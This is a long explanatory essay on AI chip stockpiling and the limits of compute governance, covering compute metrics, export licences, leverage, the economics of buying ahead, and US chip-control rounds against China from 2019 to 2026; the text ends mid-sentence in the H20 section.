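# Chip stockpiling and the limits of compute governance

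## What compute governance controls and why chips already sold matter

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence by controlling the computing capacity, or compute, that AI systems need. Most of this compute comes from AI chips (or accelerators), processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Developers need them to train a model, a long calculation that sets the model's internal numbers, and to run the finished model for its users, which is called inference. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, became the standard example, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design others. A government that can decide who gets such chips, how many and on what terms has some say over who can build the most capable systems.

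Most compute governance tools take effect at the point of sale. But a chip keeps working for years afterwards, and a buyer who expects a restriction can buy early. A stockpile is a supply of chips, parts or chipmaking machines bought ahead of need or in larger numbers than current use requires. The central difficulty is how much control a government keeps once buyers have stockpiles.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

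Anyone with a copy of a training method or dataset can make another for almost nothing and send it across a border in seconds, and the original owner may never find out. A chip is a physical object that somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool, and while one company is using it, another cannot.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the general case, starting from this difference. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can exclude a buyer because sellers can refuse to supply chips. Chips are also easy to count and measure, so regulators can write numerical rules, and very few companies can make them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips,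 and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used with them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines TSMC depends on. Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025.

The argument for compute governance is good, but it applies mostly to new chips. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and a data centre typically needs about twice the power of the chips inside it, so 10,000 working chips need about 20 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The same chips stored in a warehouse draw no power. Excluding buyers also becomes harder after a sale, because it depends on the seller, who usually has no further involvement once the buyer has paid. Chips are easy to count at the factory but harder to track with every resale.

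### FLOP, TPP and H100-equivalents

One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. A training run's size is measured in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, just as a trip's length is measured in miles and a car's speed in miles per hour.

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it represents numbers. Halving the bits per number roughly doubles the operations per second, so a seller could make the same chip look twice as fast by quoting a different format. Total processing performance (TPP), the score that US export rules use, corrects for this by multiplying operations per second by bits per number. The H100 scores about 15,800, according to *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 forecasts. Dividing that score by the bits per number gives about 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

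The usual unit for totals across many kinds of chip is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. The database lists an estimated 139,117 sales of Nvidia's H20, a model for the Chinese market, in the first quarter of 2024. These convert to 20,807 H100e, or about 0.15 each. The other ratios below come from the same data. The TPP column is approximate because it multiplies each ratio by the H100's TPP.

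| Chip | H100e per chip | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 5,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.35 | 5,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 12,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 15,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 40,000 |

The H20's ratio of 0.15 is fair for training, where arithmetic is usually the main limit, but too low for inference. A language model produces text one token (a fragment of text) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's internal numbers out of memory. If those numbers fill 70 gigabytes, an H100, which reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, can read them all at most 48 times a second. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second and can manage 57. The H20 can therefore be faster for a single user, despite having 15% of the H100's rated speed. Serving many users at once narrows or reverses this advantage, because they share each read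 and arithmetic becomes the limit again, but even then 0.15 understates the H20's inference performance.

Epoch AI has begun to measure the discrepancy with an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. Li used the index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's chip capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Any total in H100e, including those that follow, has this weakness.

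### Thresholds, licences and verification

A compute threshold is a quantity of computing above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. Training on 10,000 H100s running at a third of their rated 16-bit speed would reach that total in about 35 days. The rule applies regardless of when the developer bought the chips. But the regulator has to know that the run took place, and a developer can more easily leave a run unreported if no one has a record of its chips.

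A licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction. The leading example is the US system, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced chips sellers may send to China, mainly on the basis of TPP. According to Epoch AI, the United States has restricted advanced AI chips broadly since October 2022, tightened the rules in 2023, extended them to the H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. Refusing a licence stops a shipment, but it had no effect on the roughly 1.3 million H20s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had already sold by the end of March 2025.

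Verification means checking that those who promised to limit their computing are doing so. Suppose two governments agree that neither will train a model above a certain size. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and compare the total with the chipmakers' delivery records. If the records show 500,000 chips and the inspectors find 450,000, someone has to account for the other 50,000. Chips that a country acquired before the record-keeping began, or through a smuggler, would appear in neither count, so the totals would still match.

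### Stock, flow and the size of both

The installed base is the stock of all AI chips that have been sold and are still usable at a given date, whoever holds them. Sales are a flow, measured over a period.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Assuming chips take one or two quarters to get from delivery to operation, 12 to 16 million of those were running. The other 4 to 8 million were not yet in use, for ordinary reasons such as unassembled servers and unfinished buildings. This backlog makes stockpiles hard to identify, because chips stored until a data center has electricity look much like chips stored in anticipation of a ban. For comparison, the 10,000 H100s in the threshold example are less than a tenth of one percent of the capacity in operation.

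The stock roughly tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of the capacity at the end of that year had been on the market for less than twelve months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, alone shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If total sales have kept to the 2.5-fold pace from a base of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, the world total will be near 50 million by the end of 2026, though this extrapolates from rounded numbers and is accurate to perhaps the nearest ten million.

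Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, leaving nearly 6 million H100-equivalents with everyone else.

For any one country or company, stock and flow fit together in a simple identity:

**next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − loss rate) + legal purchases + domestic production + diverted chips**

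Every term except the loss rate is in H100e. The loss rate is the fraction of capacity lost each year as chips fail or their owners retire them. Domestic production covers chips that the country makes for itself, and diverted chips are those moved from their declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one. Epoch AI leaves the loss rate out of its world totals, reasoning that the stock grows so fast that retirements make little difference. That is sensible for the world as a whole, but the loss rate is one of the most important numbers for a buyer whom a ban has cut off from new chips.

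A sales control affects China's legal purchases, domestic production and diverted chips differently. Epoch AI's estimates for legal purchases of the A800, H800 and H20, Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market, add up to about 380,000 H100e from late 2022 to the end of 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Huawei's output at 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, some of it made with imported silicon and memory. Epoch AI's median estimate for diverted chips is 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

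| Addition to China's stock | H100e through 2025 | Effect of a ban on chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | about 380,000 | Ends them |
| Domestic production | about 710,000 | None, unless a ban also covers parts and chipmaking machines |
| Diverted chips | about 660,000 | Already illegal, so the effect depends on enforcement |

These add up to about 1.75 million H100e, excluding chips that Chinese firms bought before late 2022 and chips from smaller suppliers. Legal purchases were a little over a fifth of the total, or 27% if smuggling was at the low end of its range and 14% if it was at the high end. Most of the legal capacity was in H20s, which H100e undercounts for inference. Even with a generous correction for this, legal purchases, which a sales ban affects most directly, have been one of the smaller terms. A sales ban also does not reduce the first term, the stock that the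 buyer already has.

### Leverage

A government's leverage over an actor is the share of the actor's future usable compute that a rule can still deny or make conditional. The total includes all the compute the actor could use in some future period if the rule did not exist. Leverage is a useful measure because a chip count alone does not tell a government how much influence it has left.

Suppose two buyers each plan to add 100,000 H100e a year. Buyer A has no stockpile, while buyer B has 200,000 H100e in a warehouse, enough for two years. A complete ban on sales to both begins today. For simplicity, no chips wear out and neither buyer has another source. A's usable compute depends entirely on future sales, so leverage over A is 100% from the first day. B can follow its plan for two years. In the third year, B has 200,000 H100e in operation instead of the planned 300,000, so leverage over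 B is one third.

Demand for compute has grown, though. If both buyers' planned purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, two years' supply is 350,000 H100e, and the ban restricts the buyers much more once that supply runs out.

| Year of the ban | Leverage over A | Leverage over B, flat purchases | Leverage over B, purchases growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
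| 3 | 100% | 33% | 64% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 86% |

The stockpile gives B full protection from restrictions for two years, then partial protection that slowly shrinks. For a buyer who only wants to keep pace with competitors, this is just a delay. But two years may be enough for a buyer who needs a single large training run, or who expects a domestic chip industry to be ready by then. A reserve of 200,000 H100e equals two years of purchases at today's rate, but would last only about 17 months if B's demand is growing.

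A's 100% is an upper limit because real buyers can also use the other terms of the identity. If A could replace 40% of its lost purchases with domestically made or smuggled chips, leverage over A would fall to 60% even without a stockpile.

Leverage over chips that are years old can also be high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* distinguishes owning chips from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. The cloud companies could switch that capacity off, or a government could order them to, regardless of when the chips were sold. A rule that covers only sales provides no such leverage over a company that keeps its chips in its own data centers.

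## Why and when buyers stock up before a control

Buyer B, in the leverage example, had two years' supply in a warehouse when the ban began. Reserves like that are expensive, so a company builds one only if it expects to lose access to new chips. The decision starts with a signal such as a leaked draft rule or a ban on a slightly better chip. The buyer then estimates how likely a control is to take effect before the company would normally buy. If that probability is high enough, it orders early, but the order helps only if the seller delivers the chips before the rule takes effect.

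### The break-even condition

Buying early makes sense when:

**probability of a control × loss per chip if cut off > cost of holding the chip until needed**

The loss per chip is usually the extra cost of the cheapest replacement, which could be a smuggled chip, a domestic one or rented capacity in another country. If no replacement exists, the loss is the profit the chip would have earned. The cost of holding a chip includes interest on the purchase price, storage, and the value the chip loses as better ones come out.

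Buying a chip before a control pays when the expected extra cost of waiting is higher than the cost of holding the chip. In early 2025 an H20 cost close to $12,000. According to Nikkei Asia, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia for about a million of them at that time, in rush orders worth more than $12 billion. The other inputs in this example are illustrative. If holding a $12,000 chip costs 30% of its price per year and the company buys it six months before needing it, the holding cost is $12,000 × 0.30 × 0.5 = $1,800. If a control would make a replacement 50% more expensive, a company that waited would pay $6,000 more. Buying early then pays when the probability of a control is above 1,800 ÷ 6,000, or 30%.

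| Change to the example | Holding cost | Loss if cut off | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,800 | $6,000 | 30% |
| Chip costs $24,000 | $3,600 | $12,000 | 30% |
| Holding costs 15% a year | $900 | $6,000 | 15% |
| Holding costs 50% a year | $3,000 | $6,000 | 50% |
| Bought 3 months early | $900 | $6,000 | 15% |
| Bought 12 months early | $3,600 | $6,000 | 60% |
| Replacement costs 25% more | $1,800 | $3,000 | 60% |
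| Replacement costs 100% more | $1,800 | $12,000 | 15% |
| No replacement, $30,000 profit lost | $1,800 | $30,000 | 6% |

The chip's price doesn't affect whether stockpiling is worthwhile, because the holding cost and the premium both rise in proportion to it. The buyer's alternatives matter a great deal. A company that can rent chips abroad at a small premium has little reason to stockpile, while one with no alternative should buy early even if it thinks a ban is unlikely.

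The same condition determines how large a reserve should be. The later a buyer will need a chip, the more it costs to hold, so the buyer should keep adding chips until the holding cost of the next one equals the expected loss. With the original inputs, a buyer should hold six months' supply if it puts the probability of a control at 30%, a year's supply at 60%, and eighteen months' supply at 90%. The three Chinese companies ordered roughly a year's supply, so on these assumptions they acted as if a control was about 60% likely, or as if they expected a smaller chance of a bigger premium.

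A buyer with spare electricity and floor space can switch the chips on immediately, and whatever they earn reduces the cost of holding them. Expected loosening of controls raises that cost. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips such as the H200, an improved H100. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is about a sixth as powerful as the H200. A company that had stockpiled H20s would have good reason to regret it once it could buy H200s.

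### How long buyers have

Buyers often have time to stock up before a control is officially announced, as well as between the announcement and the date it takes effect. In October 2023 BIS announced tighter chip rules that were due to take effect on 17 November, about a month later. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, cited press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year. Buyers who believed those reports could expect another update within about a year and prepare for it without waiting for official notice.

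A savings clause extends the window further by letting shipments already under way arrive on the old terms. Exporters want one so that a new rule does not strand their cargo, but it also means that a buyer's chips only have to leave the seller before the deadline. A legal summary on JD Supra describes such a clause in the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025. Exporters also had four months to comply.

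Postponing a restriction also gives buyers more time. The Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, found that pauses in new US tariffs until August 2025 encouraged importers to keep buying ahead through July. In November 2025, BIS suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to companies connected with those on its lists (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). Because the suspension had a fixed end date, connected companies that expected the rule to return knew how long they had to buy.

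Buyers have the most warning of a restriction when a chip was designed to comply with the existing rules. After the United States blocked the H100, Nvidia made the H800 for China, and after a further tightening it made the H20. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes a cycle in which Chinese companies buy chips that fall just below the limit and stockpile them, expecting the next restriction. The best chip the rules allow sells well, and it is also the obvious next one to restrict. A Chinese technology executive told Nikkei Asia that the whole industry had expected the H20 restriction. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had started preparing the year before.

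Stockpiling also depends on how quickly the seller can deliver. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 1.3 million H20s in fifteen months, or about 87,000 a month. At that pace, an order for a million would take nearly a year to fill. Nvidia could fill it faster by selling from stock or raising production, but Tang and Tran point out that manufacturers need long-term commitments for advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip's die to its memory. If delivery takes six months and the government gives one month's notice, the buyer has to order five months before the announcement, when a control may still look unlikely. Leaks and predictable targets therefore help a stockpiler more than formal notice does.

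Money and electricity also constrain stockpiling. A million H20s draw about 400 megawatts, so the data centres housing them would need about 800 megawatts. A company without that much power has to store some of the chips, which lose value without earning anything.

The buyer's own government may also limit stockpiling. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approves imports of foreign chips selectively, sometimes on condition that the company also buys domestic ones, and has cautioned firms against buying foreign chips they do not strictly need. Such a policy leaves Chinese companies with smaller reserves than they would choose, although it also builds up the domestic supply that would replace imports after a ban.

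### What the rule-maker can change

The simplest response to stockpiling is to give no notice. US law exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult the public first, and BIS often issues interim final rules, which bind exporters while it collects comments. It did this in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In November 2026 it put a rule into force three days after filing it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The drawback is that BIS learns about mistakes only after they have begun to harm exporters and their customers. BIS issued the affiliates rule with immediate effect in September 2025 and suspended it less than two months later.

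A long notice period also gives opponents time to fight a control. Comments on the AI Diffusion Rule were due on 15 May 2025, the day exporters had to start complying, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Industry and foreign governments used the four months before that date to protest, and BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

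Giving a month's notice of a control probably weakens it less than it seems to. At the average H20 pace, a month of extra sales is about 13,000 H100e, less than 1% of the 1.75 million that China added through 2025. If rush orders tripled the pace, it would be a little over 2%. The share would still be small after allowing for the H20's better inference performance. Making a control take effect immediately matters more when the seller has a large inventory ready to ship. Otherwise, most of the damage comes from stockpiling during the year or so when buyers expect the rule but the government hasn't written it.

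BIS can also notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. A letter takes effect immediately, and one letter to Nvidia covers most of the market because Nvidia makes most of the chips concerned. But it binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar chip can keep selling until it gets a letter too. Outsiders cannot see or comment on the terms. When the recipient tells its shareholders, buyers of other chips learn what BIS is worried about.

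A reserve is less valuable if a control might also cover chips already sold. If the buyer in the example thinks there is a 50% chance that a control would cover stored chips, in which case the reserve would save nothing, its break-even probability of a control rises from 30% to 60%. If such a control would also make it lose the $12,000 it had paid, buying early would not pay at any probability. But a retroactive rule would also hurt lawful buyers and give future customers a reason to prefer suppliers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has been cautious about this. It said in May guidance that genuine data-centre operators need not stop using chips they already held, though its November rule gives some of them 90 days to get a licence.

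A quantity cap leaves early buying legal but limits how large a reserve buyers can build. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries 49,901 H100e each through 2027, first come, first served. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that governments would use their full allocation and put national priorities first. A cap like this encourages everyone to buy early, even those who had no plans to.

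Most of the burden falls on countries that are not the target. Malaysia expected about 3,500 megawatts of data centres by 2027, nearly half for advanced AI chips. 49,901 H100s need only about 70 megawatts. American cloud companies could have installed more chips under separate permissions, but Malaysian firms would have had to rely on those companies or apply for special status.

A cap can also grow with the market. The January 2026 policy limits H200 sales to China to half of equivalent shipments to US customers, so Chinese buyers can build a larger reserve as US purchases increase. Some researchers put the limit at just under a million chips.

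### What economists have measured

Most of the evidence on anticipatory buying comes from tariffs, which have public dates and detailed customs records. *Tariff Front-Running* (Carreras-Valle and Lee, 2026) matched shipping records to the accounts of 5,776 US public companies from 2012 to 2019. Companies facing their first significant tariff increase began to raise imports and inventories about four quarters before the tariff, compared with companies that faced none. One quarter before it, their imports were 8.9% higher and their inventories 2.7% higher. Formal trade investigations opened about 11 months before the first tariffs, so importers seem to have reacted to the investigation instead of waiting for the decision. In the paper's model, companies then use up the extra stock over three to four quarters.

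Even a small risk of a control can lead buyers to stock up. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States decided every year whether to keep its tariffs on Chinese goods low. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, found that imports rose before each decision and fell after renewal, although importers put the chance of losing the low rates at only about 3.2% a year. This fits the break-even condition if goods are cheap to hold for a few weeks. At a holding cost of 10% a year, buying one month early costs 0.8% of the price, while a 3.2% risk of a 30% price increase has an expected cost of about 1%.

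The closest parallel to chip controls is a dispute between Japan and South Korea, because the supplier's government imposed the restriction. In July 2019 Japan began to require approval for every shipment to South Korea of three chemicals used in chipmaking, though it never blocked the trade. Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, compared monthly imports before and after. South Korea bought 94% of its photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, from Japan. Those imports rose 92% in the month of the announcement, had fallen by 66% two months later, and took a year to return to normal. Samsung also bought six to ten months' supply through a Belgian company with a Japanese owner.

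Japan supplied only 43% of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride, and imports from Japan fell by 82% in the same month, as buyers turned to other suppliers. Kim concludes that buyers stockpile when they depend heavily on one country and switch suppliers when they do not. But Japan supplied almost the same share of the third chemical, fluorinated polyimide (45%), and imports of it from Japan rose by 9% that month. Dependence on one country cannot fully explain this difference, and how easily a factory can change suppliers probably matters as much.

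Economists at the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found a similar contrast after the United States announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods in May 2024. By July, imports of electric vehicle batteries from China had grown over 15 percentage points faster than predicted, while steel and aluminium imports showed no such rise. American buyers had few other sources of batteries, and Chinese factories were using only 40% of their capacity, so they could fill the extra orders before the tariffs began in September. Chinese buyers of AI chips similarly depend on a foreign supplier, but that supplier has far less spare capacity. As Huawei produces more, they will find it easier to switch to its chips.

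Sellers must also be willing to sell before a control takes effect. Afesorgbor (2016), in *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade*, studied sanctions from 1960 to 2009 and found that threats increased trade with the target while actual sanctions reduced it. He suggested stockpiling as the reason but did not measure stocks. But Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Threat of Sanctions*, found that after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, its imports of goods that governments later sanctioned fell by 34% compared with its other imports before the sanctions began. Exporters had probably started to wind down their Russian business, while shipments of such goods through friendlier countries rose. In this respect, chip controls look more like the tariff cases, since Nvidia had a strong incentive to sell as much as it could before the deadline.

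Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found in *Throwing sand in the chips* that four rounds of US restrictions between 2020 and 2023 cut US chip exports to China by 21%, while other countries' exports of chipmaking machines to China rose by 66%. They interpret the increase as China preparing for tighter limits. It could also reflect Chinese factories replacing American suppliers or expanding with state money, and trade data cannot separate these explanations.

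The tariff results probably understate how strongly buyers respond to a chip ban. A 25% tariff can cost an importer at most 25% of the price. With a holding cost of 30% a year, even an importer certain of the tariff should store no more than ten months' supply. If a ban doubles the price of a chip, the same calculation justifies up to 40 months' supply. Limited production will usually stop buyers from stockpiling close to that much.

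Stockpiling is also harder to measure before a chip ban than before a tariff. Economists who study tariffs can compare the affected goods with unaffected ones and then watch imports dip as companies use up their stocks. Legal imports of chips collapse after a ban whether or not buyers have a reserve, and demand for AI chips was rising almost everywhere before the bans. Nikkei Asia's sources described the H20 orders as stockpiling, but the orders also came during a surge in Chinese demand after the AI company DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

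## What buyers did in each round of chip controls, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2025 the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in four rounds. It also published limits for most other countries but never enforced them, and in late 2025 it began to loosen its controls. Buyers had between zero days and sixteen months to prepare.

The table gives the main dates and quantities. The delivery figures include ordinary purchases, because companies rarely disclose how many chips they bought as a reserve.

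| Round | Public warning | Took effect | Ordered or delivered beforehand | How long buying ahead helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | May 2019, then May 2020 | September 2020 | Inventories up 71 billion yuan in 2019 | About a year for phones, several years for network equipment |
| A100, H100 | None | 26 August 2022 | Ordinary A100 purchases only | Hardly needed, since a substitute arrived within months |
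| A800, H800 | June 2023 | 23 October 2023 | About 160,000 H100e delivered, over $5 billion of 2024 orders at risk | At least 18 months for training |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | Never (due 15 May 2025) | No reliable figure | No effect |
| H20 | Early 2025 | 9 April 2025 | At least $16 billion ordered, about $4.6 billion delivered | A few months at most |
| H200 (loosened) | December 2025 | January 2026 | 879,000 chips licensed by May 2026, about 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong | Depends on Beijing |

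### Huawei, 2019 to 2020

On 15 May 2019 the US government added Huawei to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply, according to Burke and Benson's timeline of chip controls for the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus. The listing left a large gap because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could still make the chips that Huawei designed for its phones and base stations. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap in May 2020 by extending the ban to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools. Chips already in production could still ship for 120 days, until mid-September.

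Huawei used the sixteen months to stockpile. Its annual report for 2019 lists inventories of 167.4 billion yuan, up 73%, or about $10 billion, from a year earlier. That figure includes unsold phones and raw materials as well as chips. Press reports in May 2020 said Huawei had up to two years' supply of the most important American parts, mainly Intel server processors and Xilinx programmable chips.

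The reserve helped Huawei's telecoms equipment business more than its phone business. Revenue from its consumer business, mostly phones, fell from 483 billion yuan in 2020 to 243 billion in 2021, partly because Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in November 2020. Revenue from telecoms operators fell only from 303 billion to 282 billion yuan over the same period, then rose slightly in 2022. A phone maker needs tens of millions of new chips a year, and customers expect faster ones each time. Base stations sell in far smaller numbers and can use the same chip for years, so a stockpile lasts much longer.

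The reserve delayed the damage to Huawei's phone business by about a year, roughly a third of the three-year gap before Huawei had a comparable replacement. Without the reserve, it would probably have run short of phone chips by the end of 2020. The replacement came in August 2023, when Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) put that processor just a few years behind TSMC's best. In network equipment, the stock and the remaining suppliers together seem to have covered the whole gap. Huawei later stockpiled AI chip parts as well.

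### A100 and H100, 2022

The second round gave buyers no notice. The government's letter reached Nvidia on 26 August 2022 and applied immediately to the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Five days later, Nvidia told investors that about $400 million of expected Chinese sales that quarter were uncertain. Burke and Benson note that the government then let Nvidia handle A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility for another year. That authorisation covered order fulfilment and logistics, so it did not give Chinese customers a grace period. On 7 October, BIS published a rule that made the letter's terms general law.

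Nobody in China could have stockpiled H100s, because the chip was only just reaching the market. Some companies did hold A100s from ordinary purchases. The best-known owner was High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek. It had acquired about 10,000 A100s, or 3,200 H100e, for its own research before the ban.

Chinese buyers soon had little need for a reserve, because Nvidia made chips for them that complied with the October rule. The rule restricted a chip only if it combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on the A100, left its arithmetic unchanged, and called the result the A800. Nvidia had the A800 in production before the end of the third quarter, and the press reported it in November. By March 2023, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800, an H100 with slower links, in their cloud businesses. Slower links hurt very large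 training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but engineers can work around much of the loss.

The ban therefore delayed Chinese companies by a few months and reduced their efficiency somewhat. The rule's design weakened the ban far more than any purchases made beforehand.

### A800 and H800, 2023

This time buyers had a warning, because the Wall Street Journal reported on 27 June 2023 that the US government was considering tighter limits. In August the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024.

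BIS announced the new rule on 17 October. It dropped link speed as a test and restricted chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some slower chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. These limits covered both the A800 and the H800. The rule was due to take effect a month later, and Nvidia, which had already filled its 2023 orders, tried to bring forward some deliveries planned for 2024. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the rule applied to its chips immediately. According to Lim, more than $5 billion of orders for 2024 were at risk.

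Epoch AI estimates that legal purchases of the A800, H800 and H20 through 2025 totaled about 380,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) attributes about 220,000 of that to the H20. That leaves roughly 160,000 H100e of A800s and H800s that had already arrived, from about a year of sales.

At the $10,000 per A800 that the August report implies, the $5 billion of cancelled orders would have bought 500,000 A800s, or 160,000 H100e. So the rule denied Chinese companies about as much compute as they had received in the previous year. They recovered part of the loss within months by buying H20s, which Nvidia started selling in early 2024.

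The chips that did arrive stayed useful for a long time. In late 2024, more than a year after the ban, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. In spring 2025 Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that many developers of large Chinese models still relied on H100s and H800s they had bought earlier. He thought running out of them would seriously hold back the training of advanced models. The 2023 purchases delayed the ban's full effect on training by at least eighteen months.

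The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, blames the government's slowness for this. H800s were on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked them. The criticism is fair, though an earlier ban might not have prevented V3 in particular. DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic in an 8-bit format that the A100 does not support. In a 16-bit format, High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s would have matched about 1,600 H800s, so on paper the training run would have taken ten or eleven weeks instead of eight. The greater loss would have been in the experiments before the final run, which usually take much more computing than the run itself.

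### What companies said about their reserves

After the October 2023 rule, investors asked Chinese technology companies how long their chips would last. Several answered, and their answers can be partly checked against what they did later.

Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the start-up 01.AI, said in November 2023 that it had enough Nvidia chips for about eighteen months. The company had borrowed money to buy them. In January 2025, a few months before that supply should have run out, 01.AI gave up training very large models, mainly because of the cost, and turned to smaller models and business customers.

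Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts the same month that the company had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China, enough for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model. The claim was never cleanly tested, because Tencent kept buying chips. The Institute for Progress found evidence in Tencent's publications that the company may have trained Hunyuan-Large, released a year later, on H20s, which were not yet on sale when Lau spoke. In May 2025, after the H20 ban, Lau again said that Tencent had enough chips for several more generations. By November 2025 Tencent was spending less on equipment than it had planned, which Lau attributed to the supply of AI chips.

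Both of Lau's statements could be true. They concerned training, while most of Tencent's growth in demand came from inference, such as running the DeepSeek model it added to its messaging app WeChat in February 2025. A chip reserve big enough to train a few models can be far too small to serve hundreds of millions of users.

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2023 that the company's chip reserve would let it keep improving its Ernie chatbot for one to two years. About seventeen months later, Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 chips of its own design. This suggests that the estimate was about right and that the reserve lasted until Baidu had a substitute.

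Alibaba gave the gloomiest signal that same month when it cancelled plans to list its cloud business separately, citing uncertainty created by the new chip rules. The cancelled listing is better evidence than a confident remark on an earnings call, because executives who want to reassure shareholders have good reason to overstate their chip reserves.

### The AI Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025

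There is little evidence that buyers stockpiled chips ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, even though its national caps and four months' notice seemed to give them both a reason and the time to do so. The Commerce Department confirmed on 7 May 2025, eight days before exporters had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Any buyers in capped countries who had rushed to import chips were therefore preparing for caps that were never enforced.

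Billing records cannot show how many chips buyers in capped countries rushed to import. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address in the year to January 2025, but Nvidia shipped less than 2% of its sales there, because customers use Singapore to centralise invoices. Demand for AI chips was also growing in nearly every capped country, regardless of any deadline.

Chinese companies rushed to buy H20s in early 2025, and executives told Nikkei Asia they feared that Washington would restrict the chip. *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (Shilov, 2025) suggested that the rule caused the rush, but this is probably wrong. The rule dealt with chips above the TPP limits, which Chinese companies already could not buy without a licence, and the H20 was below those limits.

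### The H20, 2025

Within weeks of taking office, the Trump administration was reported to be considering limits on the H20. On 9 April 2025 NPR reported that the White House had dropped the idea after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. The same day, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April and said it expected to write off $5.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell and purchases it had already committed to.

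Press reports and estimates of the H20 purchases seem to disagree:

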